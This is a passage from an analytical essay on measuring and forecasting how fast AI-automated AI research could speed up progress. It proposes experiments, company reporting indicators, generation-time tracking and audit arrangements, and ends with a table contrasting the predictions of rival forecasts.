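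If small training runs usually rank ideas correctly, or if the trend across sizes predicts the right ranking, a company can run many useful experiments on the chips it has. If the ranking keeps changing as runs approach the size of the largest models, large experiments are the scarce input, and the sceptics are probably right that compute would limit the speed-up. Only a few companies can run tests at the largest sizes. They could start with their own records of how ideas that looked good in small runs did in large ones, although those records contain few large tests of ideas that looked bad.

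Their other experiment would measure how much software progress comes from data. A simple version trains four models with equal compute, one for each combination of old or new algorithms and old or new data. Suppose the new algorithms alone cut the compute needed for a given score to a third, the new data alone cuts it to a quarter, and both together cut it to a twelfth. Data would then account for 56% of the progress, measured in doublings of efficiency. Ho and Whitfill say that a large share for data could make them less confident in a software intelligence explosion. The experimenters would have to separate human-made data from AI-made data, because an automated laboratory could keep producing AI-made data.

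One reader of the proposal would rather study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty learning from few examples. That would help forecast when full automation will arrive, but it would not show how fast progress would be afterwards.

### Experiments with the researchers

None of these experiments varies the researchers, although the forecasts of 250 and 2,000 depend on what much better researchers could do. A natural addition is to hold the chips fixed and vary the researchers' speed or quality.

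Speed is the easier of the two to imitate. To mimic a person who thinks five times as fast, the organisers could give someone five weeks instead of one for the same problem, keep the total compute the same, and run every experiment at a fifth of its normal speed. Waiting for results would then take up as much of the person's thinking time as it would for a fast thinker. Redwood Research's formula predicts 2.4 times as much progress. If progress is instead the harmonic mean of labour and compute, the figure is only 1.7.

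With the same spread of output as before, telling these apart would take about 115 people in each group and nearly 14 researcher-years. At a million dollars a year per researcher, pay alone would be about $14 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but almost anyone else would struggle to. Having each person work at both speeds, on different problems, would remove differences between people from the comparison and could reduce the cost considerably.

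To test research taste, the organisers could show top and median researchers the same record of past experiments, give each researcher the same compute, and have coding agents run the experiments they choose. Kokotajlo and Lifland based their factor of 3.25 for taste on the opinions of eight acquaintances. If the measured factor were 1.8, squaring it as they do would give about 3 instead of 10, and the multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher would fall from 250 to about 80. Distinguishing 1.8 from 3.25 would take around 45 people in each group. No single company has 45 researchers as good as its best one, so several companies would have to take part.

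Testing successive AI models on the same problems with the same chips could show whether taste keeps improving beyond the human range, which a trial on people can't. Gains that stay as large from one model to the next would favour the very large multipliers, while shrinking gains would favour an acceleration that levels off. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend a related comparison between people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. They note that skilled participants are expensive, but that adding an AI-only group to an existing test of human experts costs very little.

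### What company records could show

Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report indicators of automation. To estimate the returns to research effort, they say, one needs to know how research spending divides among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. The two kinds of compute need separate figures because companies with the same total can differ greatly in how much they rely on AI. For example, two companies might each spend 30% of their research budget on people and 70% on compute, but one spends 60% on experiments and 10% on AI labour, while the other spends 10% on experiments and 60% on AI labour.

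The split would also help estimate σ. If a company spends its budget well and AI labour becomes ten times as cheap relative to experiments, the ratio of its labour spending to its experiment spending changes by a factor of 10^(σ−1). The ratio falls by about two thirds if σ is 0.5, falls by a little over a third if σ is 0.8, and stays the same if σ is 1. So if companies put a growing share of their money into experiments as AI labour gets cheaper, labour is a poor substitute for compute.

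This would leave at least two problems. Companies may not have found the best split, because their tools change every few months. They would also have to report the sizes of their experiments, or nobody could tell whether the scarce input is compute in general or experiments near frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on which they assumed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the experiment count doesn't show whether researchers ran more experiments per chip.

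The same publication describes something close to a natural experiment. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the lost allocation, so total compute hardly changed while experiments on the most capable models became much scarcer. OpenAI did not report how this affected research progress. A sharp slowdown would be evidence that large experiments are a bottleneck, though one week is short and the restrictions caused disruption of their own.

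*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen indicators. Four concern only human oversight, and the rest track how much of the research AI does or how fast it goes. These five are among the most useful for judging the speedup:

| Indicator | What growing automation would look like | What else could cause it | Obstacle to collecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | Larger training runs, dearer chips, waste | Little, since companies already track it |
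| Division of compute among activities | Internal AI use grows faster than customer use | Changes in customer demand | Highly sensitive commercially |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | It falls faster | Better data, larger training runs | May require extra training runs |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Funding, changes of strategy | Little for numbers, more for performance |
| Researchers' use of time | More time goes to directing and checking AI | Changed priorities | Tracking software and privacy |

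Most of these measure whether AI does the work, not whether the work goes faster. A company could hand nearly all its research to AI and still be held back by waiting for experiments to finish. Steady hiring of researchers also wouldn't show that automation has stalled, because people may become more valuable until AI can do the last few tasks. The compute needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to measuring progress, but it can keep falling while the best achievable score stays the same.

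### How long a generation takes

Ord thinks it may be good policy to require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Generation times that keep shrinking would be evidence for very large speedups. If they stop shrinking at a few weeks, the acceleration levels off. If training and testing still take many months after AI has taken over most of the work, the sceptics are right that there is a bottleneck.

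The reports would also have to include how much each generation improves on the last, because a company that releases models twice as often, each with half the improvement, is not progressing any faster.

It would take a while to tell from the generation times alone whether they will keep shrinking or level off. Suppose each of one company's generations takes 80% as long as the last, starting from six months. A second company follows the same pattern but can't get below four months. The first company's generations take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months, and the second's take 6, 4.8, 4 and 4. The third generations differ by only about five days. The difference reaches almost a month in the fourth, about a year and a half after the start.

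Records of what takes up the time in each generation of AI development would be more useful at an earlier stage. If people spend most of a six-month generation deciding what to do, AI might eliminate most of that time. If one long training run takes up most of the six months, automating the researchers' work saves little time. Ord similarly recommends looking at how quickly and how far generation times can fall, as well as at measured returns.

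### A full list of research activities

Newman wanted someone to write down everything that goes into a new model, so that people could look for work the forecasts had missed. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far. O\*NET is a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its closest entry to AI research, for computer and information research scientists, lists 15 tasks so broad that the first could describe almost any work with computers.

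Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks done at frontier AI companies, drawing on earlier studies and brainstorming. It sorted them into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Running, for example, includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to customers. Epoch AI split a task if its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI is not used) to 5 (AI does the work with little or no human involvement).

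This covers much of what Newman thought was missing, including datasets and hardware maintenance. It is much less useful for calculating a speedup, because it doesn't give the time each task takes or show which tasks have to wait for others. Suppose AI does 57 of 60 tasks instantly and people do the other three at their usual speed. Research can go 100 times as fast if those three take 1% of working time, but only 5 times as fast if they take 20%, even though the ratings are the same in both cases.

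Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also warns that AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. For instance, an AI may never need to write a memo, so some tasks on the list could disappear without anyone automating them. A list of what people at a company do will also tend to miss delays at its suppliers, which were among the sceptics' main concerns.

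OpenAI has since used the six categories to classify its agents' output, which grew in all of them from January to August 2026. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January, and technical help and run monitoring later grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share. This is consistent with people still making the important choices, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who decides, because a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out.

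Adding working hours, waiting times and the uplift on each task would turn the taxonomy into the inventory Newman asked for. Companies could collect the hours with the time-tracking software that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose, and outside researchers could design the surveys.

### Signals to watch as automation proceeds

The clearest sign of a strengthening loop would be the pace of progress doubling again, then doubling once more in less time, while compute and staff keep growing at their usual rates. One doubling isn't enough, because a new training method could also cause it. For example, Epoch AI's capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. New methods would be an unlikely explanation for repeated doublings, because one would have to happen to arrive each time AI became a better researcher.

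Outsiders would have trouble measuring this quickly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's own calculations from before and after Claude Mythos Preview. Progress sped up 1.86 times if the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. Individual scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro is seven points wide, about as much as Anthropic's models now gain in three months. Outsiders would also need companies to disclose their experiment compute as well as their training compute.

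A second sign would be labour uplift that rises without faster progress. In its July note, METR named the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop, and comparing uplift with progress would measure much of that effect. Forecasters disagree widely about how much uplift it would take to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated about ten times the uplift it observed, or around 40 if the observed uplift was 4. In a post, Redwood Research guessed about 5, and the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8.

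The disagreement becomes enormous at higher speeds. The table assumes that software supplied two thirds of progress before AI helped and that software progress rises with a fixed power of labour:

| Uplift that doubles overall progress | Implied power of labour | Uplift needed for 25 times the software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | about 290 |
| 8 | 0.44 | about 1,500 |
| 40 | 0.25 | about 420,000 |

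If the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in the autumn was accurate and caused the whole doubling, the power is 0.37 and the last column would be about 6,200. If the uplift then rose to 50 and the pace of progress didn't change, that would be strong evidence of a bottleneck. The pattern would have to last for about a year, because better research takes months to reach a finished model. The uplift would also need to be measured by something more reliable than staff opinion, since employees who increasingly overestimate their tools would produce the same pattern. Timed tasks would help, as would asking teams how much compute they would give up to keep their AI, as OpenAI has done.

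It also matters whether AI starts to do well on tasks that are hard to check. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The significance of this rise depends on which tasks make up the 26%. If they are mostly coding and debugging, AI has yet to take on the harder parts of research, where results are difficult to check.

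Whenever a company approves a large training run or divides compute among teams, it could ask staff whether AI proposed the options and whether anyone changed the AI's recommendation. This would show how much influence AI has, but not whether its choices are good. A better test would give equal budgets to research directions chosen by AI and by people, then have judges compare the results months later without knowing who chose each direction. METR could also ask models again to design new AI evaluations. If its staff began to adopt the designs, AI would have improved greatly at a task it recently failed completely.

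### Evidence that arrives late or stays private

Many of these indicators lag behind the change they measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that by the time the numbers look worrying, there may be much less time to intervene. They also describe how a single remaining human task could hold back an otherwise automated laboratory. When AI takes over that task, progress may accelerate dramatically while the indicators barely move. For example, if AI's share of the work rises from 98% to 99.5%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises from 50-fold to 200-fold.

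Ordinary reporting schedules would also become too slow. At 25 times the old pace, a quarterly report would cover more than six years' worth of progress, and a year-long experiment would span 25 years' worth. Some experiments are already getting harder to run, as METR found with its randomised trial of AI coding tools.

For this reason, Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and put them into effect as evidence comes in. Someone must then decide beforehand which result would trigger which response. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which the automation metrics they publish would trigger limits.

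The most informative records are also the most commercially sensitive. A breakdown of compute would show competitors how many chips a company has and how productively it uses them. Companies might also understate automation to avoid regulation, and outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so this evidence has to come from inside companies.

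Giving auditors access solves part of the problem. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. But access doesn't let other people repeat the analysis, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. In a milder case, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate.

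Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies send governments confidential reports, which might be published as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company and be enough to show that the pace had risen, but they would be much less useful for estimating σ, which depends on how individual companies respond to changing prices. Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest placing auditors permanently inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. These auditors could compare uplift, compute and progress month by month, though outsiders would still have to trust their findings. OpenAI says the law should require companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

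### Where the predictions differ

The forecast of a large acceleration that levels off is the hardest to test early because, until growth slows, it matches the forecast of very large speedups. The sceptics' predictions differ from both sooner, since they expect bottlenecks to matter even at modest speeds. The table assumes that AI has taken over most research tasks and that computing power grows no faster than before.

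| Evidence | Very large speedups | Large acceleration that levels off | Bottlenecks keep speedups small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Keeps doubling, at shorter intervals | Rises steeply, then steadies or falls | Stays within a few times the old pace |
| Labour uplift and progress | Both keep rising | Both rise, then progress stops responding | Uplift rises, progress barely does |
| Tasks that are hard to check | AI overtakes the best people soon after it masters coding | AI overtakes people, but further gains shrink | People keep doing important parts for years |
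| Generation times | Fall to days or less, or each generation achieves far more | Fall, then stop at weeks or months | Stay long because of training, data or testing |
| Researchers with a hundredth of the compute | Still produce around a tenth of the usual output | Produce perhaps 5 to 10% | Produce only a few per cent |
| Better researchers with the same compute | Gains continue well beyond human ability | Gains continue for a while, then shrink | Gains are small from the start |
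| Spending as AI labour gets cheaper | Labour's share holds steady or rises | Labour's share holds steady or falls slowly | Experiments take a growing share |
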